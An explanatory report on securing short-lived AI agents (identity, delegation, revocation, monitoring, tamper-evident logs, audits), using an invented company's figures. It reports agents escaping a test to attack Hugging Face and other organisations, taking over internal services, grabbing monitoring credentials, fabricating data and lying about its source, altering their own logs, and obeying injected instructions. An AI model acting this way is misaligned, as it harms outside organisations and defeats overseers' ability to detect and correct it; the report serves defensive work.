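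Suppose that on one day the orchestrator logs 10,000 starts, the inventory gains 9,700 entries, and the identity service issues 10,140 credentials. The differences of 300 and 140 could misstate the number of unregistered agents and excess credentials, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The company has to match the three lists by instance number, allowing for a few agents that start just before midnight.

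Suppose 100 of the credentials were renewals for agents that ran longer than usual. The other 10,040 went to different instances, and matching them gives these illustrative results:

| Start logged | Registered | Credential issued | Instances | What it could mean | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 9,665 | Normal operation | A small sample, to see whether the details agree |
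| Yes | No | Yes | 300 | The inventory failed, or a template skips registration | Start times and templates |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 | The agent stopped early, or it used a stored password | Whether it finished its task |
| Yes | No | No | 15 | It crashed at once, or someone started it by hand | How long it ran and who started it |
| No | Yes | Yes | 10 | A start record went missing, or someone copied a registration | Which machine asked for the credential |
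| No | Yes | No | 5 | The container failed to start | The orchestrator's error messages |
| No | No | Yes | 65 | An agent is running outside the orchestrator, or other software uses the same service | Which account asked, and what the credential has opened |

Three hundred fifteen agents started without being registered. The inventory also had 15 entries with no logged start, so comparing total starts with total entries undercounts the unregistered agents. Seventy-five instances received a credential without a logged start.

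The security team should start with the 65 instances that have only a credential. Unless these belong to a known test system, the team should suspend their credentials before investigating, since an intruder who can obtain credentials may already be using them. The 300 unregistered agents are more likely to have an ordinary explanation. The company starts about seven agents a minute, so a 43-minute failure of the inventory would leave about 300 unregistered. If the agents all started within 43 minutes, the team should look for such a failure. If their starts are spread over the day and they share a template, that template probably skips registration.

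The 20 agents without credentials are easy to overlook. An agent that corrected a ledger without ever receiving a credential must have gained access another way, perhaps with a password that a developer put in its prompt.

A day with no mismatches also needs checking, because the comparison itself may have failed. The Aurite paper describes a component, discovered while the system was being built, that had verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The company can guard against this by starting one harmless unregistered agent each day and confirming that the comparison finds it.

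One part of Aurite's discovery method does run in the pilots. The system refuses any type of action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, so operators can see what agents are trying to do. It keeps one line per type of action because refused agents tend to try again. If the 833 reconciliation agents each tried 50 times in a day to issue a refund, they would add 41,650 lines to a log of every attempt but only one to this record. The record stores the names of an action's parameters, such as "amount", but never their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

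### How an agent gets an identity

Workload identity, a short-lived credential based on verified facts about running software, gives the company a reliable way to register agents as they start. SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, already supports this. For the matching sub-agent, the process could run as follows:

1. Engineers write one rule for the template. It might require the approved image, a particular service account and one of the company's own machines.
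2. The orchestrator starts the container. A small helper program beside it, called a sidecar, asks the identity service for a credential.
3. The identity service checks facts that the platform reports about the container, such as what is running and where. The agent can't choose these facts itself. Engineers call this check attestation.
4. If the facts match the rule, the service creates an inventory entry and issues a credential with the instance's own number. The credential lasts a few minutes and works only with a private key that the instance holds.
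5. When the agent connects to the bank-record service, each side proves its identity to the other. The service takes the agent's identity from the connection itself and ignores any name that the agent writes in its message.
6. The sidecar renews the credential if the task runs long. Otherwise it expires.

The fourth step requires agents to be registered before they can do useful work. If the service can't write the inventory entry, it issues no credential, so the 300 unregistered agents in the example could not have received theirs. The drawback is that a 43-minute inventory failure would now stop 300 agents from working instead of leaving them unrecorded, though that is preferable for agents that can change customers' accounts.

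The company should still keep the orchestrator's log separate. When one service writes both the inventory entry and the credential, the two will nearly always agree, so comparing them proves little.

*Five Primitives* reports that the sidecar was the largest obstacle to adoption, because every governed agent needs an extra container and a change to its deployment. According to the paper, checks inside the agent's own program are enough if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, does not deal with outside parties and does not need to prove its conduct to anyone.

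A valid identity also doesn't show whether an agent will behave properly. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, distinguishes the identity of a model, an agent's configuration, a running workload and delegated authority. Workload identity shows that a trusted container is making the connection, but not what the agent inside will do. If the matching sub-agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice, its credential remains valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that systems should authorise each tool call separately, taking into account who delegated the task and for what purpose.

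### Giving sub-agents less authority than their parents

Letting a sub-agent use its parent's credential is the easiest way to give it access, but also one of the worst. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF, the body that writes many internet standards, Karthik Rampalli said that the receiving system then attributes every request to the orchestrator. If one of three agents reads the wrong customer's records, nobody can tell from the log which one did it.

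A sub-agent should instead get its own identity and only the part of its parent's authority that it needs. The rule is an intersection of three sets:

authority granted = authority requested ∩ parent's authority ∩ template's maximum

Suppose the reconciliation agent may read one customer's invoices and bank records, correct that customer's ledger and send a reply. It asks for a sub-agent that can read the bank records and correct the ledger. The matching template allows reading but not corrections, so the identity service gives the sub-agent only read access to that customer's bank records. The sub-agent's credential should also expire no later than the reconciliation agent's.

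*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) describes a service of this kind, which Artis calls a credential broker. Each delegation produces a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what. An agent can renew its credential a limited number of times, and renewal never adds permissions. Artis is recommending his own pattern, and he reports no trial of it in the article.

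The credential must also include the customer's identity. Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, an interview with Itamar Apelblat of the security company Token Security, describes a hypothetical attack that shows why. Someone writes to a support desk, claims to be locked out of an administrator's account and gives its number. One agent copies the number from the message, and another resets the account's credentials because the request came from a trusted agent. Neither checks whether the sender has any right to that account. Both agents stay within their permissions, but the only thing limiting them to one customer is text that an outsider wrote.

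Narrowing permissions doesn't limit the total amount of work. If a parent agent may correct 20 ledger entries and passes the same limit to three sub-agents, they could correct 60 between them. The ledger therefore has to count corrections for the whole task. Separate chains of delegation can also lead to the same agent, as Surapani and colleagues point out. If one document-reading agent serves two customers at once, it needs a separate credential for each request, or it may use one customer's permission to answer the other.

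### Credentials that outlive their agents

Many systems issue credentials called tokens, which are pieces of signed data that a service accepts as proof of permission. Suppose the company gives each six-minute agent a token that lasts an hour. Each token stays valid for 54 minutes after the work has ended:

10,000 × 54 minutes = 540,000 minutes = 9,000 token-hours a day

At any moment, about 375 valid tokens belong to agents that have finished and 42 belong to running agents. A valid token stolen at random would therefore have a 90% chance of belonging to a finished agent.

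| Token policy | Time valid after the agent ends | Token-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 54 minutes | 9,000 |
| 15 minutes | 9 minutes | 1,500 |
| 5 minutes, renewed once | About 4 minutes | 667 |
| 7 minutes | 1 minute | 167 |
| One hour, but revoked when the agent ends | 30 seconds, if revocation takes that long | 83 |

The shortest-lived token isn't always the best. A five-minute token expires before the agent finishes, and its replacement outlasts the agent by four minutes. A seven-minute token would fit the company's agents better. In the last row, the token stays valid for the full hour if the revocation fails.

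Artis makes a similar calculation for 100 agents at a time, with two-minute tasks, 15-minute tokens and 1,000 rounds of work a day, and gets 21,666 hours of unnecessary exposure. But if the rounds run one after another, at most 720 fit into a day, which still leaves 15,600 hours.

Token-hours measure the opportunity for misuse, not the likely damage. Permission to read one invoice for an hour is less dangerous than permission to make payments for a minute. The risk also depends on whether a thief can use the token without anything else. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can present it. They recommend methods that tie a token to a private key. If the key exists only in the agent's container, deleting the container makes a stolen token useless, even if it has 54 minutes left. But an intruder inside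 the container could copy both the token and the key, and a saved snapshot might preserve both. The company should keep keys out of snapshots and issue new ones when a sandbox resumes.

### Revoking access during an incident

Short lifetimes ordinarily take care of leftover tokens, but a company that finds an agent misbehaving can't always wait several minutes for its tokens to expire. Artis proposes four levels of revocation: one token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task, or all tokens in a chain of delegation. He aims for a revocation to take effect everywhere in under 30 seconds. That is too slow to prevent damage done within seconds, but it could stop sub-agents still working on a poisoned task.

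The invented company also needs to revoke access by template version, because a flaw in version 31 affects every copy of it. It should stop issuing credentials to that version before it cancels the existing ones, because otherwise the next copy to start gets a new credential.

A revocation works only if the receiving system gets notice of it. Artis calls for receiving systems to be able to verify a chain of delegation offline. An offline check can confirm a signature and an expiry time, but it can't detect that a credential was revoked a minute ago. For that, the receiving system needs either frequent revocation updates or an online check.

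Aurite's system checks a kill switch online before authorising each action, so using the switch stops an agent at its next action, even if its credential has not expired. The check has to be fast because every action waits for it. If the checking service fails, the system refuses all actions. An hour's failure would stop the 42 running agents and prevent about 417 new ones from working.

Neither method reverses a payment that has already gone through. Cancelling an agent's identity also doesn't cancel other keys the agent obtained during its task, so the security team has to find those in the instance record and the logs and revoke them separately.

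### Agents that never register, and agents nobody uses

The company can make bypassing registration mostly pointless by having the ledger, the bank connection and its own model account accept only credentials from the identity service. An unregistered agent may still run, but it can't reach anything important.

A ledger of agents' actions fails when an employee gives an agent their own password, which Fisher and Galluzzo describe as common, because it then records everything the agent does under the employee's name. Shared keys cause similar confusion. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them.

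An agent like this may appear in none of the company's three lists, so the company needs other evidence, such as unexpected charges from model providers, connections from office laptops to those providers, code that creates agents, and user accounts whose activity is too fast for a person. None of these proves that an agent exists, since many people use AI models without agents. The search can also miss agents, because an employee who pays for a model personally and works from home would leave few traces.

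If an unregistered agent has done no harm, the first response should usually be to help the employee register it. Apelblat and the NIST paper both favor making the secure way of working the easy one. If registering takes three weeks and copying a password takes ten seconds, people will keep copying passwords.

Unused agents present the opposite problem, because they may be registered correctly but never appear in the record of instances. Token Security found that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it examined had never been used but still had live credentials, and that 51% of chatbots' external actions used credentials written directly into their settings. Token Security sells identity security for agents, and the interview doesn't describe how it chose its sample, so these rates may not hold at other companies. It plausibly explains that business users create many of these chatbots as quick experiments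 and that nobody is clearly responsible for removing them.

The company can find unused templates and credentials by comparing the template list and all live credentials with recent starts. It could disable any template that hasn't run for 30 days and ask the owner whether to restore it. Recording each template's expected schedule would help the company avoid disabling those that run rarely, such as one for year-end accounts. If the owner has left and nobody claims the template, the company should revoke its credentials too.

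### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The company can build most of this with existing standards, but no finished standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity. In April, Otsuka and colleagues judged SPIFFE and the related IETF work on workload identity ready for use, but only for establishing identity. They rated OAuth 2.0, the common standard for granting limited access, a partial solution because it handles one delegation well but not a long chain from a parent agent through successive sub-agents.

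The IETF's WIMSE group is writing the standards for workload identity. Its format for workload credentials was in last call, the group's final round of comments, according to IETF slides from July. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. WIMSE had adopted this draft by September, so the group has agreed to develop it but has not necessarily approved its contents.

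The draft had wide support at the July meeting, but one participant objected that it confused different concepts, and another asked the group to separate agents from workloads. The distinction matters for an inventory because counting workload identities or sandboxes does not give the number of agents.

Work on access across company boundaries is further along. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, reports that the IETF's steering group has approved a specification for identity chaining. For example, a reconciliation agent that needs records from a customer's bank first exchanges its token at its company's authorisation server for a short-lived grant addressed to the bank. The bank's server checks the grant and issues its own token, so the bank knows who authorised the request without receiving the company's internal token.

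DeCock also describes an early draft that would let the bank demand human approval for a particular payment. The bank signs a description of the payment, so the agent can't alter it without detection. This is much better than letting the agent describe its own request, but approval requests would have to be rare. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many start approving them without reading. If just 1% of the company's agents needed approval, someone would have to make 100 decisions a day.

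In June, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in and sharing identity information, announced two working drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers actions that need something further, such as approval or consent, before a system can allow them. The other covers access to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to them. A separate profile, for a standard called CAEP, would help different companies' systems exchange warnings that someone has revoked a session or changed a credential. DeCock wrote in August that the foundation's members would vote on the profile between 26 September and 10 October.

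NIST's work is at an earlier stage. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February concept paper from the agency's cybersecurity centre, asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task. It also asked how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November talk. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, offers a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, but the draft project description is still to come. (The page now calls the systems "SI agents", for "super intelligence", which may confuse anyone searching for the original project.)

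The two-level inventory uses both kinds of identity that NIST asks about, a fixed one for each template and a temporary one for each instance. The invented company can issue both now with SPIFFE and use OAuth for access between companies. It will have to choose its own format for chains of sub-agents, which should be simple enough to convert once a standard exists.

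## Monitoring agents while they run and keeping evidence afterwards

Short-lived identities let the invented company tell which agent made a request. But an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice still has a valid identity. The company has to monitor what the agent does to catch this, and it has to save records before the orchestrator deletes the container so it can explain the damage later.

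### Five places to watch an agent

Suppose the reconciliation agent reads a hostile invoice and then tries to send a customer's bank records to an outside address. The company could notice this at any of five places:

| Place | What a monitor there can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The invoice, the model's messages, each tool call and its result | What a script does once it is running, and agents that use another harness |
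| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections attempted | The agent's reasons, and work that remote tools do elsewhere |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic, and misuse of a permitted destination |
| Cloud control logs | New accounts, storage and servers, changed permissions, requests for credentials | Most of what happens inside the container |
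| Receiving service | Each request that arrives and the records it touches | The agent's task, and its requests to other services |

Only the harness's record contains the hostile invoice, so only that record can show why the agent tried to send the data. It shows much less about what scripts do, because the harness may log only the tool call that starts a script, even if the script then opens hundreds of files. A sensor in the operating system can log each file the script opens, provided the sensor runs outside the container, where neither the agent nor the script can switch it off.

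In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes three alerts on its own side before or after the attack. They followed a sweep of the internal network on 27 June, the failure of an overloaded service on 4 July, and unusual identity-related calls on 19 July. None of them came from software that read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI estimates that its current transcript monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it is a good reason to monitor the harness as well as the infrastructure.

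During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent sent data out through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff noticed the unusual traffic through network monitoring and contained the incident within an hour, according to *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026), an opinion article by an engineer at the bank Capital One.

Organizations whose systems were entered by agents had mixed success in detecting them. Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security signals, and several signals together revealed an intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, so a rule that counted suspicious requests per machine might have found few from any one. In June, by contrast, an OpenAI agent opened files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer,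 and government systems didn't detect it. Australia's prime minister said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Checks before an action and alerts after it

A monitor can hold a tool call until software approves it, or it can examine the call afterwards and raise an alert. The difference is large for short-lived agents. If an agent runs for six minutes and an alert takes 10, the alert arrives four minutes after the agent has ended, even if the agent misbehaved in its first second.

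Faster alerts can stop some agents. Suppose an agent that lives for a time L is equally likely to misbehave at any point in its life, and the company needs a time d to notice and stop it. The probability that the agent is still running is

P(still running) = 1 − d/L, or zero if d is longer than L

If such agents run for six minutes, the company would catch 92% of them with a 30-second response time and half with a three-minute one. But stopping an agent only prevents further actions, because the payment that set off the alert has already gone through.

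A late alert is still useful because the same template will run again. The company starts about 69 agents in 10 minutes, about six of them from the template that caused the alert. Withdrawing the template protects everyone after that. Alerts can therefore limit an attack that takes many agents or many hours, but only a check beforehand can prevent a single harmful payment.

OpenAI offers a check of this kind, called auto-review, in its coding product Codex. A second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions and either asks the user or blocks the risky ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without it. OpenAI later tested it on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but calls these experiments preliminary.

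In September 2026, the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business AWS published joint guidance that centres on checks made before an agent acts. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, the guidance calls for software that evaluates every tool call and refuses anything that no rule allows. High-impact actions should be referred to a person, however confident the model is. Automatic "circuit breakers" should suspend an agent that crosses a threshold, without waiting for anyone to confirm. This suits the company's agents well because they are easy to replace.

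The guidance also proposes measuring attack surface minutes, the time a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. Suppose version 31 of the reconciliation template goes live with a flaw at 10:00, engineers withdraw it at 14:00, and the last agent using it finishes by 14:06. That makes 246 attack surface minutes, during which about 139 agents started with the flaw, even though none ran for more than six minutes. The measure therefore has to be calculated for the template rather than for each agent.

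Counting attack surface minutes is a sensible way to compare designs, for example to decide whether a daily scan is frequent enough. But nobody can calculate them for an undiscovered flaw, and a minute of access to exchange rates counts the same as a minute of access to payments. As Help Net Security points out, agents act in milliseconds, so even one attack surface minute is a long time.

### What it costs to check first

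Checking every action takes time. Suppose the company's agents make 40 tool calls each, or 400,000 a day in total. (The figures in this part are illustrative.) A simple rule that takes 10 milliseconds per call adds 0.4 seconds to a run, which is barely noticeable. A model that takes two seconds per call adds 80 seconds.

Runs would then last 7 minutes 20 seconds, and the company would have about 51 agents running at once instead of 42. Its seven-minute tokens would also expire before the agents finished their work. If only 4 of the 40 calls can change anything, the company can apply simple rules to all 40 and use the model only for those four, which cuts the delay to just over eight seconds.

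Checking more calls also causes more mistaken blocks. If the model wrongly blocks one harmless call in 1,000 and checks all 40 of each agent's calls, about 3.9% of agents will have a call mistakenly blocked, or 390 agents a day. Checking four calls per agent reduces this to about 40 a day. At Anthropic's rate of one block in 47,000 decisions, which counts both correct and mistaken blocks, checking all 40 calls would lead to eight or nine blocks a day.

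The checker can also fail. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and the company starts about 3,650 agents in that time. If the harness refuses every call while the checker is down, customers wait. If it allows every call, the agents run unprotected, and an attacker who can overload the checker can remove the protection.

While the checker is down, the company can allow some actions and block others. An agent could still look up an exchange rate, for example, but it couldn't correct a ledger or send an email. A second checker helps only if it can keep working when the first one fails. Two copies that depend on the same database or the same model provider will often fail together.

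### Baselines for agents that live six minutes

Rules can't describe every kind of misconduct in advance, so monitoring software also looks for unusual behaviour. This requires a baseline, a record of normal behaviour. SANS and AWS recommend starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. They warn against reusing software built to monitor human users, which may flag a coding agent's ordinary burst of activity as an attack.

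The company can build up 30 days of history for a template, even though no single agent will ever have that much, because the template's copies do similar work. The company runs about 25,000 reconciliation agents in 30 days, and it can record which tools each one used and in what order, how much data it read, how many customers' records it opened and how many sub-agents it started. If nearly all of them open one customer's records and a new agent opens three, the harness can suspend that agent within seconds of its start.

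A template that runs 20 times a day produces only 600 runs in 30 days, too few to reliably set a rule meant to flag the most unusual run in 1,000. Collecting 25,000 runs in a week wouldn't be enough either, because they would leave out the end of the month, when bookkeepers do different work. The company should require both a full month of data and a minimum number of runs. A template for year-end accounts may never meet both conditions, so the company should rely on fixed limits and human review for it.

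The company also needs to plan for the number of alerts. If it tracks 10 independent measures and flags the most unusual 0.1% of runs on each, about 1% of runs, or 100 a day, will set off an alert. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day.

A template can also change before its 30 days are over. AWS's *Agentic security*, a summary of the joint guidance, recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents do. In another post, AWS notes that updated models, revised prompts and new tools can each alter behaviour. If the company revises a template weekly, it can keep the old baseline for comparison and give the new version a tenth of the work for a day. That would be about 83 runs, which gives a 57% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs. The test would catch an obvious change but miss most rare ones.

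Living baselines can adapt to misconduct. OpenAI found that its agents' unauthorised probing of their surroundings became more common over part of a training run. With a baseline updated every week, each small increase might have counted as normal. A company that uses a living baseline should therefore also keep a fixed one from the version it last reviewed, and compare new runs with both. It should also track totals for each template, because 100 agents that each send out one small file may look normal individually.

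AWS sells products for this kind of monitoring, and neither its summary nor Help Net Security's account includes trial results showing how many attacks a 30-day baseline catches. The riskiest agents are already running while the company collects baseline data. Refusing unapproved tool calls by default works from the first day, so the company should set that up before it starts collecting.

### How long discovery took in 2026

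Several incidents, described below, now have dates precise enough to measure how long developers took to discover what their agents had done.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the first break-in |
| Claude models breached three organisations | From April | Between 16 and 30 July | At least 11 weeks for the earliest |
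| OpenAI agent opened Medicare portal files | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | August, by the 12th | 6 to 8 weeks |
| OpenAI model inserted unrelated instructions into its own summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |
| OpenAI model made up earnings figures | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |

The true delays are probably longer, because the table can include only incidents that somebody found. The last two incidents are among six that OpenAI published on 16 September, along with a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The dates for those two come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, and Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the same discovery dates.

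OpenAI's first alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using a shared internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the service. They shut it down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed on 7 July. More sensors would not have fixed the decision to continue testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the episode as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

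Even on 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the test runs. The invented company would start more than 2,300 agents in that time.

Investigators needed records from both companies to connect the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and used language models to analyse it in hours instead of days. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline that combined logs from an agent's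 sandbox with Hugging Face's platform logs. Using both sets of logs, investigators could establish that the agents had accessed only five of Hugging Face's customer datasets.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the log, commercial models refused because it was full of real attack commands, so the company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. Security teams should choose and test such a model before they need one.

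According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic began an investigation in light of the attack on Hugging Face and found three unrelated breaches by its models. It disclosed them on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the breaches dated back to April. The agents had stopped running long before the investigation, so the investigators had to work from whatever records were left.

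OpenAI found the Medicare case the same way, during a review of billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents presented to Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, Australian time. The email went to a public address for security tips, where staff saw it 35 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. By then the portal had accumulated more than 127,000 attack surface minutes, counting only from the break-in. The agency's staff also checked OpenAI's account of what the agent had done against their own logs.

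At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's strategy chief agreed that the agency might never have found the breach by itself, Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, and now thinks it is better to warn people even when information is incomplete.

### How much OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

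OpenAI monitored some of its agents closely well before July. AI News reported that less than 0.1% of the activity of OpenAI's internal coding agents went unmonitored. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking tests in the research environment, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on internal coding than on research. A coverage figure is therefore of little use unless it is clear which agents it includes.

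Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune that constantly watching agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" and that he wasn't sure why a leading lab would not do it.

In its August report, OpenAI said it had extended this monitoring to training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Software reads the model's available reasoning and its actions, and should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

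Responding within an hour would have been fast enough for an attack that lasted three days. The invented company starts about 417 agents an hour, so the same response time would be too slow unless software suspended the template in the meantime.

In the most recent statements, at the October hearing, OpenAI promised more monitoring while it trains new models and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, which would come to at least $45 million over 90 days. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reported that OpenAI expects the review to last months and has already informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

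Anthropic claims broader coverage, saying that it monitors every agent action. But people review so few of the flagged transcripts that finding problems depends almost entirely on how well software ranks them. Its head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring only to the extent that its records are complete and its search would recognise such a case. The breaches Anthropic disclosed in July, like OpenAI's, happened during evaluations, so test environments need at least as much monitoring as ordinary work.

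### What to save before deletion

A company can look back only at what it kept. For each run, the invented company should save at least the following:

- The full transcript, including the documents the agent read. If the harness shortens a long conversation into a summary, the company should keep the original too. OpenAI found 27 summaries to which a model had added instructions unrelated to its task.
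- Every tool call and its actual result, as logged by the harness. The agent's own account is not enough. The model that made up earnings figures claimed they came from the website it had failed to get them from, and a log of results would expose this at once.
- The versions of the template, model, prompt and tools, and the link to the parent agent from the inventory.
- Each decision to allow or block an action, with the version of the rules in force. Goli recommends recording any human approval as well.

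The harness should send these records to separate storage while the agent works. If it waits until the end, a crash can destroy all of them.

Disks are another matter. A disk can contain things that no transcript does, such as a program that the agent downloaded or a file that a script left behind, but it is far larger. With 2 MB of transcript and 1 GB of disk per run, the illustrative totals are:

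| What the company keeps | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and tool calls from all runs | 20 GB | 7.3 TB |
| Disks from all runs | 10 TB | 3,650 TB |
| Disks from 2% of runs | 200 GB | 73 TB |

A year of transcripts fits on one large hard drive. A year of disks would take up 500 times as much space, and most of it would be copies of 12 disk images that the company already has. Saving only the files that changed would take much less space. If an average run changes 20 MB, all 10,000 runs produce 200 GB a day.

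The company could also hold every disk for an hour after its agent stops, which takes only about 417 GB of storage at any moment. An alert that arrives after 10 minutes would then be too late to stop the agent but early enough to save its disk. The company would keep disks longer if their agents set off an alert, crashed or used a rare combination of tools, plus a random 1% for comparison. A saved disk doesn't include data that existed only in the container's working memory.

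A year is a reasonable minimum for keeping transcripts, given the 2026 delays and the low cost of storage. Under a 30-day limit, OpenAI would have deleted the record of the June Medicare run in mid-July, weeks before it learned of the breach. Its current review goes back about 11 months. But the transcripts contain customers' bank records, so the company also has to restrict who can read them, remove credentials before storing them, and delete them when the year is over.

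### Signed logs and missing entries

An intruder, or an agent trying to hide a mistake, may alter the records. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or change their own outputs and message logs. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read, though a successful attempt would be harder to observe. On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Systems that agents can reach should therefore never hold credentials for the logs.

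A hash-linked log makes alterations detectable. For each entry e, the log service computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

H is a hash function, like the one that produces an image's digest, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes the fifth entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder with control of the whole log could recompute them all, so the log service signs the newest hash every few minutes and sends a copy to a separate system. The altered log will no longer match the signed hash.

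Checking one entry in a chain can mean recomputing thousands of hashes. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is among the company's 400,000 daily tool calls, the service needs to supply only about 19 hashes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

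In this design, each agent writes and signs the log entries for its own actions. Malkapuram and colleagues argue that agents therefore can't fabricate or modify evidence undetected, but this holds only for modification, because an agent can sign a false entry. An agent can also leave actions out. If it makes 41 requests and logs 40, the log is incomplete even though every signature and hash is valid.

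Having the harness write the entries and number them in order solves part of this problem. If an agent's entries run from 1 to 41 and number 23 is missing, somebody removed it or the log service lost it. Numbering can't reveal an action that bypassed the harness, such as a connection that a script made directly.

Malkapuram and colleagues suggest a stronger measure, in which the next agent in a chain refuses a request unless the log contains proof of the earlier steps. The bank-record service could likewise reject any request that has no log entry. An agent would then gain nothing by skipping the log when it deals with services that require this proof.

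For other services, the company has to compare its own log with theirs. If the ledger recorded 12 corrections from an agent and the harness logged 11, one correction is unexplained. The company can run this comparison every day for its own systems. If an agent visits an outside website it was never supposed to visit, the only other record may be in the website owner's logs, and the company will learn of the visit only if the owner notices and gets in touch.

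## Showing an auditor that the controls still work

Suppose an outside auditor is reviewing the invented company's 3.65 million agents from the past year. About 42 are still running, and the oldest of these started six minutes ago. The rest are gone, so the auditor has to examine the records they left and the software that created, checked and recorded them. If that software works reliably, the records are good evidence about those agents.

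The auditor should begin by trying to break the controls. For example, they can ask the orchestrator to start a container from an unsigned image, request a permission that the template doesn't allow, and have a test agent try to contact a forbidden address. The system should refuse each attempt and log it. The auditor should also find out who can switch off the start-up gate, and read its code, because a gate that stops one bad image may let another through. These tests show only that the controls work on the day of the visit, so the auditor also has to sample the records to find out whether they worked earlier.

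### How FedRAMP 20x works

FedRAMP 20x, the newer of the US government's two tracks for certifying cloud services, takes much of this approach. In the older track, Rev5, a provider's security plan often runs to more than 800 pages, according to *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by an engineer who led several submissions to the 20x pilot. 20x relies instead on key security indicators, short statements of what a provider should achieve. Under the current indicators, for example, a provider keeps centralised, tamper-resistant logs and gives every account and service only the access it needs, when it needs it. The provider chooses how to meet each indicator and explains its choice. FedRAMP is "intentionally vague" about which activities it expects, because cloud services differ so much.

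The provider then has to keep verifying that its safeguards exist as documented and validating that they work. For the reconciliation agents' network limits, the company would verify that its deployment code contains the rule, then validate it by showing that the network blocks forbidden connections.

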